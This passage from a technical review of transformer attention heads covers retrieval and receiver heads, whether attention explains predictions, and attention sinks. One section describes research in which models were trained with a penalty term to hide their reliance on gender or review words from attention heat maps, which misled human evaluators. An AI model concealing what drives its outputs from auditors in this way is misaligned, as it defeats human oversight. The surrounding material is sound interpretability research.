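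Retrieval without shared words also seems much harder for models at long range. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* reports tests in which a question described a planted item without using any of its content words. Every model answered correctly at least nine times out of ten when the item was 1,000 tokens back, but almost never when it was 32,000 or 128,000 tokens back. The tests measured whole models, so they don't show which heads failed, but they suggest that success on an ordinary needle test, where the question often repeats words from the needle, may depend heavily on literal matching.

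A fixed list of heads is also a simplification. Wu and colleagues found 12 heads in a long-context version of Llama 2 7B that were active in every test, while weaker heads responded only to some needles. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) identifies the active heads separately for each generated token. When the model needs to look something up, the method finds the positions that these heads attend to most and gives the model only the text around them.

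Retrieval heads are easy to confuse with induction heads because both can copy tokens. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) distinguishes them by what triggers the copying. An induction head responds to a repeated token nearby in the pattern, whereas a retrieval head finds the passage that answers a question, even if no token just before the answer is repeated. The same head may do both, but a high score on a test for one behavior doesn't show that the head has the other.

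### Receiver heads in reasoning models

Reasoning models write out long chains of steps before they answer. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) looked for the sentences that shape the rest of such a chain. They used R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a DeepSeek model with 1,920 heads, and collected one correct and one incorrect solution to each of ten difficult maths problems. The solutions averaged 144 sentences.

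Bogdan and colleagues averaged each head's attention probabilities over all pairs of tokens in two sentences, which gave a table of the attention between sentences. For every sentence, they then calculated how much attention it received from sentences at least four places later. Some heads concentrated on a few sentences, and they measured this with kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a few values lie far from the rest. If one of 20 sentences received all the attention, the kurtosis would be 18. If ten of them shared the attention equally, the kurtosis would be 1. They called the heads with high kurtosis receiver heads.

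These heads attended most to sentences that set out a plan, expressed doubt or checked earlier work, and little to calculations. Heads with high kurtosis on half of the problems tended to have high kurtosis on the other half, with a correlation of 0.67. The top 16 heads tended to attend most to the same sentences (0.60), but so did randomly chosen heads, to a lesser extent (0.45).

To test whether the favoured sentences mattered, the researchers had the model continue the text 100 times with each sentence kept and 100 times with it replaced. Sentences with high receiver-head scores tended to influence later text more, but the correlation was only 0.22.

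A separate suppression test masked attention to one sentence in all layers and heads and measured how much the model's predictions changed in each later sentence. One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first counted four digits for each of the five sixes and got 20, then converted the number and got 19. Suppression linked the sentence that first raised doubt about 20 to the one that gave 19, and both to the later passage that explained the discrepancy. Across all solutions, these links correlated only modestly with the results of the replacement experiment, at 0.20 overall and 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart.

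Suppression blocks every head, so it tests a sentence's influence but not the importance of receiver heads. To test that, Bogdan and colleagues ablated receiver heads on 32 problems and compared the result with ablating other heads from the same layers.

| Heads ablated | Accuracy without receiver heads | Accuracy without other heads |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| 512 | 27.7% | 37.3% |

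The intact model scored 64.1 percent, and ablating 128 heads of either kind made no significant difference. The two kinds differed clearly only when 512 heads were ablated, more than a quarter of the heads in the model. Receiver heads as a group therefore seem to matter more than others, but the experiment gives little reason to think that any particular one is essential.

The sentence scores also depend on position. Later sentences compete with more earlier text for attention, which lowers their scores, but they are closer on average to the sentences that follow them, which raises their scores. The researchers found no sign that this invalidated their results, but their only correction for it was to exclude nearby sentences.

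*ATTNPO* (2026) uses labels to find similar heads. It labels the steps of a solution as essential or redundant and searches for heads that attend more to the essential ones while the model writes its final answer. It leaves hard problems out of this search because exploration that looks redundant in them may contribute to the solution.

### Do the same types recur across model families?

Broadly they do, but their location, number and importance vary.

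| Head type | Where researchers found it | What varied |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 2 | Importance for few-shot learning, which falls with model size |
| Function-vector | The same three families | Scores were very low in Llama 2 7B and the smallest Pythia |
| Retrieval | Llama 2, Mistral, Yi, Qwen1.5 | 12 heads were always active in a Llama model, 36 in a Yi model |
| Name mover | GPT-2 small | In GPT-2 medium, some heads with a direct effect don't attend to the names |
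| Receiver | DeepSeek's distilled Qwen 14B and Llama 8B | Concentration in late layers, and a difference from the base model, only in Qwen |

Some of this agreement follows from the method. Some heads always rank highest on any score, so a study that selects the top 2 percent of heads in every model will find "function-vector heads" even where the scores are low. Comparing the scores themselves, or the effects of ablating the heads, is more informative than counting the models in which a type was found.

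Wu and colleagues compared retrieval scores head by head and found correlations above 0.8 between a base model and its fine-tuned versions, but below 0.1 between model families. They attribute the low figure to different training, but it would be low even if both models had equally many retrieval heads doing the same job, because head numbers don't correspond across families. The high correlation within a family is more useful, because it means that a retrieval head identified in a base model is a good candidate in its chat version.

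The architecture may influence where heads form. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) found previous-token heads in layers 1 to 5 of a small model with latent attention, but all five induction heads in layer 12. The paper suggests that sharing one compressed vector for keys and values pushes induction heads into the same layer. The tests used short stories of 64 tokens, where natural repetition could affect the scores. The hypothesis is also based on only one model and would need testing in DeepSeek's full-size models.

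*The Anxiety of Influence* (2026) proposes another type of attention head in GPT-2 and Pythia-160M, which registers whether a token has appeared before but doesn't predict what comes next. Wang and colleagues' duplicate-token heads do something similar, so whether this is a new type depends partly on how narrowly one defines duplicate-token heads.

### When a promising pattern meets an intervention

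Two studies from autumn 2026 got different results from this test. Qwen3 models can skip their written reasoning when the prompt contains an empty block where the reasoning would go. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) examined which heads pass this signal on. About 90 percent of heads gave the block less than 1 percent of their attention, and only five to seven heads per model gave it 10 percent or more. Preventing the heads that attended to the block most from attending to it, with random heads as a control, confirmed that a small set carried most of the signal.

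*Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) examined whether heads that responded to repetition might build the model's representation of concepts. This was plausible because they lay in many of the same layers as heads that represented concepts, and the two properties were correlated across heads. But ablating 130 of the repetition heads didn't weaken the concept representation, and ablating random heads damaged it more. Ablating the repetition heads did reduce the model's accuracy on the task, so they contributed to it in some other way.

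In both studies, researchers used attention patterns and similar observations to find candidate explanations, then used interventions to choose between them. They found the backup name movers and function-vector heads only through interventions, so a search that starts from distinctive patterns can also miss important heads.

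## Does a high attention probability mean that the token mattered?

A high attention probability does not by itself show that the token mattered. In the three-token example, the token with two thirds of the attention contributed least to the head's output. Even when a token contributes a lot, later layers may not use that contribution, or other tokens may supply the same information. But researchers in the 2010s often presented heat maps of attention as explanations of a model's decisions, and in 2019 several groups began to test whether this was justified.

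Part of the dispute is about what an explanation has to achieve. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what produced the output, and plausible if people find it convincing. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) notes that an explanation can be one without the other. Suppose a hiring model rejects an applicant because of a postcode. A heat map that highlights "no relevant experience" is plausible but not faithful. If a stray comma caused the rejection instead, a heat map that highlights the comma is faithful, but few people would find it convincing.

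*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) gives a measurable definition of faithfulness. Importance scores must predict, within a stated tolerance, how the model reacts to a stated kind of intervention on the input. The interventions must also produce inputs like those in the training data, because the model's reaction to other inputs may be a poor guide to its normal behaviour. A score can therefore be faithful for one kind of intervention and not for another.

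### Weak correlations and alternative patterns

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied a kind of model then common for classifying text. A bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions, computes a vector for each word. A single attention layer adds up these vectors, weighted by one row of attention probabilities, and a classifier makes its prediction from the sum. The tasks included judging film reviews, sorting news articles, recognising diagnoses in hospital notes and answering questions.

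If attention explains the predictions, words with high attention should also rank high on other measures of importance. Jain and Wallace tested this with two such measures. The gradient shows how strongly the prediction reacts to a small change in a word's input, and they calculated it with the attention probabilities held fixed. Leave-one-out shows how much the prediction changes without the word. They compared each measure's ranking with the attention ranking using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones.

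The average correlation between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the dataset and class. A correlation of 0.4 means that the two rankings put 70 percent of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50 percent by chance. Leave-one-out agreed with attention about as weakly, although it usually agreed much better with the gradients. When a simple layer that handles each word separately replaced the LSTM, attention correlated with gradients at 0.48 to 0.84. Much of the weak agreement therefore seems to come from the LSTM, which mixes information between words before the attention layer receives it.

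Jain and Wallace then changed the attention probabilities of trained models and nothing else. In one negative film review, the model attended strongly to "waste". They found a pattern that attended to "was" instead and gave the same prediction, a probability of 0.01 that the review was positive. Shuffling the original probabilities at random changed the prediction by a median of only 0.006. For many texts in every dataset, they found a pattern very different from the original that changed the prediction by at most 0.01 (0.05 for question answering).

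Hospital notes of patients with diabetes were an exception. A few words in these notes are probably enough to determine the diagnosis, and moving attention away from those words changed the prediction.

Jain and Wallace concluded that a heat map cannot show that a model made a prediction *because* it attended to certain words. They also cautioned that gradients and leave-one-out are not ground truth, that irrelevant words may add noise to the rankings, and that the model's own attention layer might be unlikely to produce the alternative patterns.

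### Why freely chosen patterns prove little

This last point is central to Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply, *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019). A trained model computes its attention probabilities with parameters learned together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace replaced these probabilities by hand, separately for each text, so they didn't show that any model would produce such patterns.

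Alternative attention patterns that give almost the same prediction are also easy to find. Suppose a review contains "brilliant", "moving" and "superb", and each word's vector contributes a value of 5 towards "positive". Every possible attention pattern over the three words then gives 5, but this doesn't make the words irrelevant. An average review in the film dataset has 179 tokens, so 179 probabilities combine into a single number, and many different patterns can produce the same one. When the model is confident, even patterns that produce different numbers can give almost the same prediction. If the number rises from 6 to 10, the probability of "positive" only rises from 0.9975 to just under 1, well within the tolerance of 0.01.

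Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four stricter tests. They first checked whether the models needed attention by training versions that attend equally to every word. This made almost no difference on two news datasets, so changing the attention there couldn't be informative. They then trained eight copies of each model from different random starting points to see how much attention patterns vary without an adversary. Patterns for film sentences (the SST dataset) were quite stable, but those for patients without diabetes already varied a lot.

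In the third test, they gave the LSTM's attention probabilities to a simpler model that processes each word without its context. If the probabilities were arbitrary, they should not help another model. In the fourth test, they replaced the hand-made patterns with a trained adversary, a complete model that learns to copy the original's predictions while keeping its attention as different as possible from the original's. The adversary uses one set of parameters for all texts. The table gives F1 scores, a measure of classification accuracy with a maximum of 1.

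| Model and source of attention | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, learned | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| LSTM, equal | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Word-by-word model, equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Word-by-word model, learned by itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Word-by-word model, taken from the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
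| Word-by-word model, taken from the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simpler model did better with the LSTM's attention than with attention it had learned itself, and usually did much worse with the adversary's. This is good evidence that the LSTM's attention contains information about which words are useful for the task. It is weaker evidence about faithfulness, because a pattern can help a second model without showing what the first one relied on.

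The trained adversaries also supported part of the original warning. A model can reach almost the same predictions with clearly different attention. On the film reviews, one adversary matched the LSTM's F1 score, and its predictions differed from the LSTM's by an average of only 0.014, although its attention differed by an average of 0.405 on a scale from 0 to 0.69. However, its attention patterns were less extreme than the hand-made ones, so Jain and Wallace's method exaggerated how different the attention can be.

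### Removing the most-attended parts

A direct way to test whether a highly attended item mattered is to remove it. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set the highest attention probability to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1 and checked whether the classifier changed its decision. They compared this with removing a randomly chosen item. Their main model attends first to the words in each sentence and then to the sentences. They tested it on classifying questions by topic and reviews by rating, with five or ten possible classes.

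Removing the most-attended sentence usually had more effect than removing a random one. In 8 to 12 percent of texts, depending on the dataset, removing the most-attended sentence changed the decision while removing the random one did not, and the reverse was much rarer. But in 84 to 90 percent of texts, neither removal changed the decision. This surprised Serrano and Smith, because these models typically attended to ten sentences or fewer. A likely reason is redundancy, since a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any of which is enough to classify it.

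They then removed items in ranked order, starting from the top, until the decision changed. A better ranking should need fewer removals. Ranking by attention was better than a random order, but ranking by gradient (how sensitive the decision is to each attention probability) often needed fewer removals. In each of the 16 models that mixed information between words or sentences before the last attention layer, the gradient ranking changed the decision with fewer removals on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention ranking did. In some of the models with a recurrent network, the decision often didn't change until nearly all the items had been removed.

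In models without such mixing, far fewer removals were enough, and attention did about as well as the gradient or better. This agrees with Jain and Wallace's result for the simple layer. Attention is a reasonable guide to which words matter when each vector still represents one word, but it becomes less reliable as the vectors take in more information from the surrounding words.

### Training a model to hide what it uses

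In the experiments so far, nobody tried to mislead the reader of a heat map. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, did. They chose words that a model needs for its task and added a penalty to the training objective:

penalty = −λ log(1 − m)

where m is the share of attention on the chosen words and λ sets the strength. With λ = 1, the penalty is 4.6 if these words get 99 percent of the attention, and 0.01 if they get 1 percent. The table shows results for λ = 0.1.

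| Task and model | Words to hide | Attention on them | Accuracy | Accuracy without the words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician or surgeon, BERT | Gender words | 13.9% → 0.01% | 97.2% → 97.2% | 95.0% |
| Gender of a person, LSTM | Pronouns | 96.8% → below 0.000001% | 100% → 100% | 63.3% |
| Sentiment, BERT | The whole review | 96.2% → below 0.01% | 90.8% → 90.7% | 50.4% |
| Sentiment, LSTM | The whole review | 77.7% → 0.04% | 76.9% → 60.6% | 49.1% |

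In the sentiment task, each text consisted of a review and an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia, so a model could do no better than chance without using the review. BERT classified the reviews almost as well as before, with practically no attention on them. The LSTM lost much of its accuracy, so the trick doesn't always work.

Pruthi and colleagues found two ways in which the simpler models managed this. The LSTM carried information about the forbidden words into the vectors of their neighbours. It still identified over 99 percent of people's gender correctly after the researchers had set all remaining attention on the pronouns to zero. A model without a recurrent network can't do this. It made the vectors of the forbidden words much longer instead, so that a tiny probability multiplied by a long vector still had an effect. (Measuring the length of each contribution, as Kobayashi and colleagues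 do, would expose the second trick but not the first.)

They also showed the results of the physician-or-surgeon LSTM to three graduate students. With ordinary attention, the students thought that gender had influenced 66 percent of the predictions. With the manipulated attention, they thought it had influenced none, though the model still relied on gender. They rated the manipulated heat maps 2.67 out of 4 for trustworthiness, compared with 3.00 for the originals. Three people are a small sample, but the case shows how an explanation can be plausible and wrong. An auditor who sees only a company's heat maps couldn't rule out that the model had been trained this way.

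### What carries over to deep transformers

Apart from the tests on BERT, nearly all of this evidence comes from small classifiers with only one or two attention layers, so we can't assume that the correlations and removal rates also hold for Llama or Qwen. Serrano and Smith explicitly left open how multi-head attention would behave.

The argument from mixing carries over, since every layer of a deep transformer mixes information between positions. The lesson about redundancy also applies, and self-repair adds to it. Pruthi and colleagues' result applies fairly directly because BERT is a transformer. But they trained the model to deceive, so their result doesn't show that ordinary training has this effect.

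The tests with alternative patterns are harder to apply to transformers. In the recurrent classifiers, the final attention layer was the only route from the words to the prediction, so its one row of probabilities could at least have explained the prediction completely. A transformer with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 rows for its last token alone, and the residual stream carries information past all of them. If replacing one head's pattern leaves the prediction unchanged, the other heads were probably enough to produce it. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection also matters more here, because a researcher who can choose all 1,024 rows freely will almost certainly find some combination that leaves the prediction unchanged.

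*Order in the Court* (2021) mentions a more basic objection by Bastings and Filippova, who asked why researchers use attention to measure a token's importance when methods designed for that purpose already exist. One reason is computation, since deleting every token in turn takes one run of the model per token.

### When different patterns give the same output

Brunner and colleagues prove that, for long texts, a head's output doesn't determine its attention pattern, by comparing the number of tokens with the number of entries in a value vector.

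Suppose a head attends to N tokens, and each value vector has d entries. A different row of probabilities gives the same output if it satisfies d equations, one for each entry of the output, and one more that makes the row sum to 1. If N is larger than d + 1, there are more unknown probabilities than equations, so the row can change in at least N − d − 1 independent directions without changing the output. The new probabilities can't be negative, but softmax probabilities are always above zero, so a small enough change in any of these directions is allowed. If one token has nearly all the attention, the change may have to be very small. The output matrix doesn't affect this result, because it multiplies the same vector in both cases.

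The smallest example has three tokens whose values are single numbers, 0, 1 and 2:

| Attention pattern | Head's output |
|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1 |
| 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.8 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1 |

BERT's value vectors have 64 entries, so a text of 128 tokens leaves at least 63 free directions. Vectors with 128 entries and a text of 8,192 tokens leave at least 8,063 free directions. In a causal model, the count depends on the row, because early tokens have few others to attend to. Usually only one attention pattern produces the output of row 50, but infinitely many produce that of row 5,000.

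Brunner and colleagues suggest removing the part of a pattern that has no effect on the output, and call the remainder effective attention. In the example, both patterns reduce to 0, 0.2 and 0.4. In BERT, raw and effective attention are identical for texts of up to 64 tokens and then become less alike as texts get longer. Effective attention also lacks the peak of attention to separator tokens that raw attention has in BERT's middle layers, which is an example of an attention sink.

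Effective attention can be negative and needn't sum to 1, so *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) uses a projection that keeps the sum at 1. In the example, this projection gives each token a weight of one third, while effective attention gives the first token no weight. Both corrections reproduce the head's output exactly, so the output alone isn't enough to determine which is the better explanation.

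*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) argues that an alternative pattern should count only if the head could have computed it from queries and keys. This requirement leaves much less freedom to vary the pattern. If the keys stay fixed and only the query may change, a BERT head has 64 numbers to adjust and 64 equations to satisfy, so comparing these totals no longer guarantees that an alternative exists.

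The pattern that the model computed can also matter even if another pattern would have given the same output. Setting the second token's probability to zero lowers the output by 0.2 under the first pattern and by 0.8 under the second, so the two patterns correctly describe different reactions to this intervention. Masking the token before the softmax, however, leaves the output at 1 under both patterns. Brunner and colleagues' proof therefore rules out the claim that only this pattern could have produced the output, but it doesn't show that the pattern is uninformative about every intervention.

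### Balanced brackets

*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) examines a related question about whole models, which is whether a transformer that solves a task must have attention that reflects the task's structure. The paper uses strings of brackets, in which "[()]" is valid and "([)]" is not. To decide which closing bracket may come next, a model must know the last unclosed bracket. An intuitive solution is a head that attends to exactly that bracket, and an earlier study had reported such heads.

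Wen and colleagues proved that a transformer can track open brackets without giving more attention to the bracket that decides the answer. In a two-layer transformer whose first layer gives each bracket's type and depth, it is enough for the contributions of each matching pair to cancel out. After "([]", the contributions of "[" and "]" add up to zero, and the feedforward part can use what remains to detect that "(" is still open. A head can achieve this while attending equally to all tokens, so its heat map would be a single colour even though only "(" decides the answer. Models with attention fixed to be uniform reached more than 99 percent accuracy.

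Ordinary training didn't favour the intuitive solution either. The researchers trained small models with two layers and one head per layer on two types of bracket, nested up to four deep. All of the models closed brackets correctly at least 97 percent of the time, but most didn't attend mainly to the last open bracket. The researchers also compared the attention patterns of 40 models that differed only in their random starting point, by adding up the squared differences between entries. On one test string, the average difference was 2.20 with position information and 2.27 without it, not far below the 2.85 between random patterns. When they fixed the first layer in advance, the difference fell to 0.24, so the architecture can restrict the range of solutions considerably.

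The comparison shows that a researcher can't infer a model's method from a single head's pattern, or conclude from an untidy pattern that the model hasn't learned the structure. However, the models are tiny and the task is artificial. They were also trained separately, so comparing them doesn't show that attention is irrelevant within any one of them. Wen and colleagues don't see a conflict between their results and circuit studies, which combine evidence from several parts of a model.

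### Tests on current language and vision-language models

Since 2025, researchers have asked similar questions about much larger models. Attention works best for locating input that the model needs. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested models with 3 to 7 billion parameters that answer questions about images. Masking the 30 percent of image patches that received the most attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 to 11.3 percentage points. For language models, *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) found that attention can predict the effect of removing parts of the prompt once a method has learned how useful each head is for that prediction. These corrected scores are no longer raw attention, but they show that attention patterns contain a usable signal.

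Attention is a poor predictor of whether an answer is correct. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* found a correlation of 0.001 between how concentrated attention was and whether the answer was correct, across 3,090 examples. *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (2026) trained a classifier to predict correctness from 11 features of the attention patterns, but its predictions were right only 52 to 55 percent of the time, close to chance. A more elaborate classifier, trained for one architecture, reached 0.725 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Both papers tested LLaVA, PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL, so their results are not fully independent evidence.

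These results refute the belief that a sharp heat map means a trustworthy answer, but they don't test faithfulness. As Serrano and Smith pointed out, an explanation of a wrong answer can be faithful. A model may attend to the right part of an X-ray, depend on it and still give the wrong answer.

*Attention Without Grounding* (2026) tests medical vision-language models more directly. It checks whether a heat map overlaps the relevant region of a chest X-ray more than it overlaps shifted or random boxes, whether it matches outlines drawn by radiologists, and whether covering the highlighted patches changes the model's output. The first two tests measure agreement with human experts, and only the third measures what the model used. Every vision-language model tested failed at least one of the three, while ordinary classifiers trained on chest X-rays passed all three.

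Attention can also be nearly the same when a language model behaves differently. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied prompts that tell a model not to use a particular word, which the model sometimes uses anyway. At the point where the model either used or avoided the word, the forbidden word in the instruction received an average attention of 0.011 when the model failed and 0.012 when it succeeded. The words "Do not" received 0.006 in both cases. So the failures don't seem to come from a lack of attention to the instruction. However, the averages cover all heads, and a difference in a few heads would barely change them.

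Two models can also attend to the same words but use them differently. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) examined whether open models can stand in for closed ones in explanations. Average attention was very similar across models, with r² (the share of variation in one model's attention that another's accounts for) between 0.747 and 0.984. But the effects of removing parts of the input agreed much less. Attention scores also depend on the method of combining heads and layers. Average attention had almost no relation to rollout, which traces attention through successive layers (r² of at most 0.054).

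Removal is also an imperfect standard for judging attention. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) fine-tuned models on information that also appeared in their prompts. After the fine-tuning, methods that score a passage by its effect on the probability of the response gave lower scores. If the model already knows that Paris is the capital of France, deleting a sentence that says so from the prompt will hardly change the answer, whether or not the model was using that sentence. Low agreement between attention and removal could therefore reflect the model's prior knowledge as much as a misleading attention pattern.

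Some tests also favor methods that give higher scores overall. They keep each token with a probability equal to its importance score and measure how well the model still performs. As *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out, a method with higher average scores keeps more of the text. Attention probabilities over 1,000 tokens average 0.001, so without rescaling, the test would delete almost all the text, and attention would look bad even if it ranked the tokens perfectly. The paper rescales the scores so that every method keeps the same expected amount of information.

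## Why do many heads attend to the first token?

In most language models, many heads give most of their attention to the first token of the text, whatever that token is. In Llama it is a start marker that the tokenizer adds to every text, and in GPT-2 it may be a word like "The". Someone who interpreted attention as importance would conclude that the model's answer depends mainly on this token. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) named such positions attention sinks in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. Clark and colleagues had already found heads in BERT that attend to separator tokens in a similar way.

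### How common are sinks?

*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a measure that several later studies adopted. The measure averages the first column of a head's attention pattern over all rows and counts the head as having a sink if the average is above 0.3. The texts used were 64 tokens long, and a head that spread its attention evenly over them would average 0.07. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) applied a stricter threshold to Llama 3.1.

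| Model | Threshold | Heads with a sink |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.3 | 77% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.3 | 92% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.3 | 97% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3 | 99% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.8 | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.8 | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.8 | 78% |

These are shares of heads, not of attention. (The introduction to Barbero and colleagues' paper also says that almost 80 percent of the *attention* in the largest model goes to the first token. The 78 percent in the table guarantees only 63 percent, because a head needs an average of just 0.8 to count.)

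Sinks hardly depend on the meaning of the text. With random tokens, 91 percent of heads in Llama 3 8B still had a sink. But when Gu and colleagues repeated a single token 64 times, the sinks in Llama and Mistral disappeared. In these models, identical tokens at the start of a text have identical residual vectors, so the heads spread their attention across those positions instead of concentrating it on the first.

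The following code, which needs eager attention, computes the average for every head and leaves out the first row, which is always 1. It also marks tokens with unusually large residual vectors, which often turn out to be sinks:

```python
out = model(**inputs, output_attentions=True, output_hidden_states=True)
first = torch.stack([a[0, :, 1:, 0].float().mean(-1) for a in out.attentions])
h = out.hidden_states[len(out.hidden_states) // 2][0].float().abs()
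massive = (h.amax(-1) > 100) & (h.amax(-1) > 1000 * h.median())
```

### How the first token becomes a sink

Each softmax row must sum to 1, so a head's attention has to go somewhere even when no token is relevant. Xiao and colleagues argue that it goes to the first token because every later token can attend to it.

The first token is also the only one that can attend only to itself, so each attention layer applies the same fixed transformation to it in every text. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, found that this moves its residual vector towards a direction that produces a very large output from a feedforward part in an early layer. The output grows with the square of the match, so a vector that matches the direction twice as well produces four times the output. In seven Llama and Qwen models, more than 98 percent of the vocabulary triggered this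 large output when placed first, but rarely did so later in a text. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, trace the trigger to a single entry of the vector that enters the feedforward part.

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calls the result a massive activation. In Llama 2 7B, two entries of the first token's residual vector reach magnitudes of about 2,600 and 1,500, while the median is 0.2. These large values appear in the second of 32 layers and stay almost constant until the last few.

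Normalisation then shrinks the other entries to nearly zero. Suppose the two large entries are 2,000 and 1,500, and a third entry, which holds information about the word, is 1. The vector's length is about 2,500. A model with 4,096 entries per vector divides by this length and multiplies by √4,096 = 64, which gives 51.2, 38.4 and 0.03. A different first word would change only the 0.03, so the head computes almost the same key for any first token. In heads with a sink, the queries of most other tokens point in a similar direction to this key, so the score is high. Gu and colleagues found that in Llama 3 8B the first token's key is shorter than average, so the high score comes from the key's direction and not its length.

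The first token's value vector is also much shorter than average, so a head that puts nearly all its attention there adds very little to the residual stream, like token 1 in the three-token example. Gu and colleagues tested whether a short value vector makes a good sink. They trained small models in which each head had an extra learned key with its value fixed at zero. The sinks moved to this key in 73 percent of heads, none remained on the first token, and the models predicted text equally well. When they gave the extra key a long value vector instead, it lost nearly all its sinks, and many returned to the first token.

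*The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation of why the first token stands out, based on how attention averages value vectors. Averaging 100 unrelated vectors of equal length gives a vector only a tenth as long, but the first token has no earlier tokens to average with, so its vector varies more. The researchers could create sinks at any position by changing the attention mask or by increasing the variance of a chosen token's vector. These interventions are stronger evidence than a correlation. The explanation is compatible with the one based on massive activations, because feedforward layers amplify the difference in both.

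However, massive activations aren't necessary for sinks. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with different kinds of normalisation. An extra normalisation step at the end of each block reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to 520, but the share of heads with a sink hardly changed (46.0 and 44.7 percent). *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) cites another experiment in which sinks remained when massive activations were suppressed. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) reports that the timing also differs between models, with massive activations appearing two layers before the sink in GPT-2, one layer before it in Pythia and in the same layer in Llama.

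### Removing the sink, and watching it form

While trying to save memory, Xiao and colleagues discovered how much models depend on sinks. They ran Llama 2 13B on a book of 65,000 tokens but kept only the keys and values of the most recent 1,024 tokens. Its perplexity rose to 5,158, so it could hardly predict the text. When they kept those of the first four tokens and the most recent 1,020, perplexity was 5.40. Replacing the first four tokens with newlines gave 5.60, so the model needed tokens in those positions, but they didn't have to be the original ones.

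Removing the first token has the same effect as masking it. If it had 0.8 of a head's attention, every other probability grows fivefold, and a head that was adding almost nothing now adds a lot. In Llama 2 7B, perplexity was 9.6 with the first four tokens kept and 3,360 without the first tokens. In Falcon 7B, the increase was only from 12.1 to 17.9.

Gu and colleagues then studied when sinks form, using models with about 60 million parameters. Sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of a 20,000-step training run. They were weaker with low learning rates and absent when there was too little training data. When the researchers replaced the first two tokens of every training text with random ones, most sinks formed at the second position instead of the first.

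Sinks almost disappeared when researchers replaced the softmax with a function that scores each token separately, so that rows needn't sum to 1. In models with a billion parameters, the share of heads with a sink fell from 45 to 2.5 percent, while the prediction error rose only from 3.07 to 3.10. Sinks returned when the researchers kept this function in a small model but made its rows sum to 1 again. This is good evidence that the fixed sum is a cause of sinks, at least in models of these sizes.

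### Are sinks useful?

On one view, sinks are a by-product of the softmax. Barbero and colleagues argue that they also help keep tokens' vectors distinct. Every attention layer mixes information between tokens, and after many layers and long texts the vectors could become too similar to tell apart. A head that attends to the first token reduces this mixing because that token carries almost no information.

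In Gemma 7B, the effect of changing one word, for example "greatest" to "best", spread much further to other tokens' vectors when the start token was left out. The larger Llama 3.1 models, which have more layers and heads to mix information, also have more attention sinks. Among small models trained on texts of different lengths, sinks were almost absent in those trained on 128-token texts and common in those trained on longer ones.

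The Gemma experiment is hard to interpret because models are rarely or never trained on input without the start token. In one of the small models that Barbero and colleagues trained with a fixed start token, leaving it out raised the prediction error from 2.69 to 7.56. Some of the additional spread in Gemma may therefore occur because the model works worse in general. The three Llama models also differ in ways other than depth.

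A result from Sun, Canziani and colleagues fits the argument less well. They trained a model to predict only tokens with at least about 1,000 tokens before them. The share of heads with a sink fell from 46 to 13 percent at the same perplexity, although the largest activation grew tenfold. If sinks mainly protected against mixing over long texts, they should have been most useful in this model. The researchers conclude that sinks let some heads ignore distant text when only nearby words matter, which is most useful when a model also has to predict from short contexts.

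The clearest evidence comes from models that have another way to switch a head off. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) added output gates like those in Qwen3-Next to a 15-billion-parameter model and compared several versions.

| Gate | Average attention to the first token | Average largest activation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 |
| On each head's output, entry by entry | 4.8% | 94 |
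| On each head's output, one number per head | 7.3% | 98 |
| On the output, shared by all heads | 30.1% | 286 |
| On the values | 29.7% | 125 |
| On the output, but the same for every text | 36.4% | 471 |
| On the output, but never below 0.5 | 45.1% | 892 |

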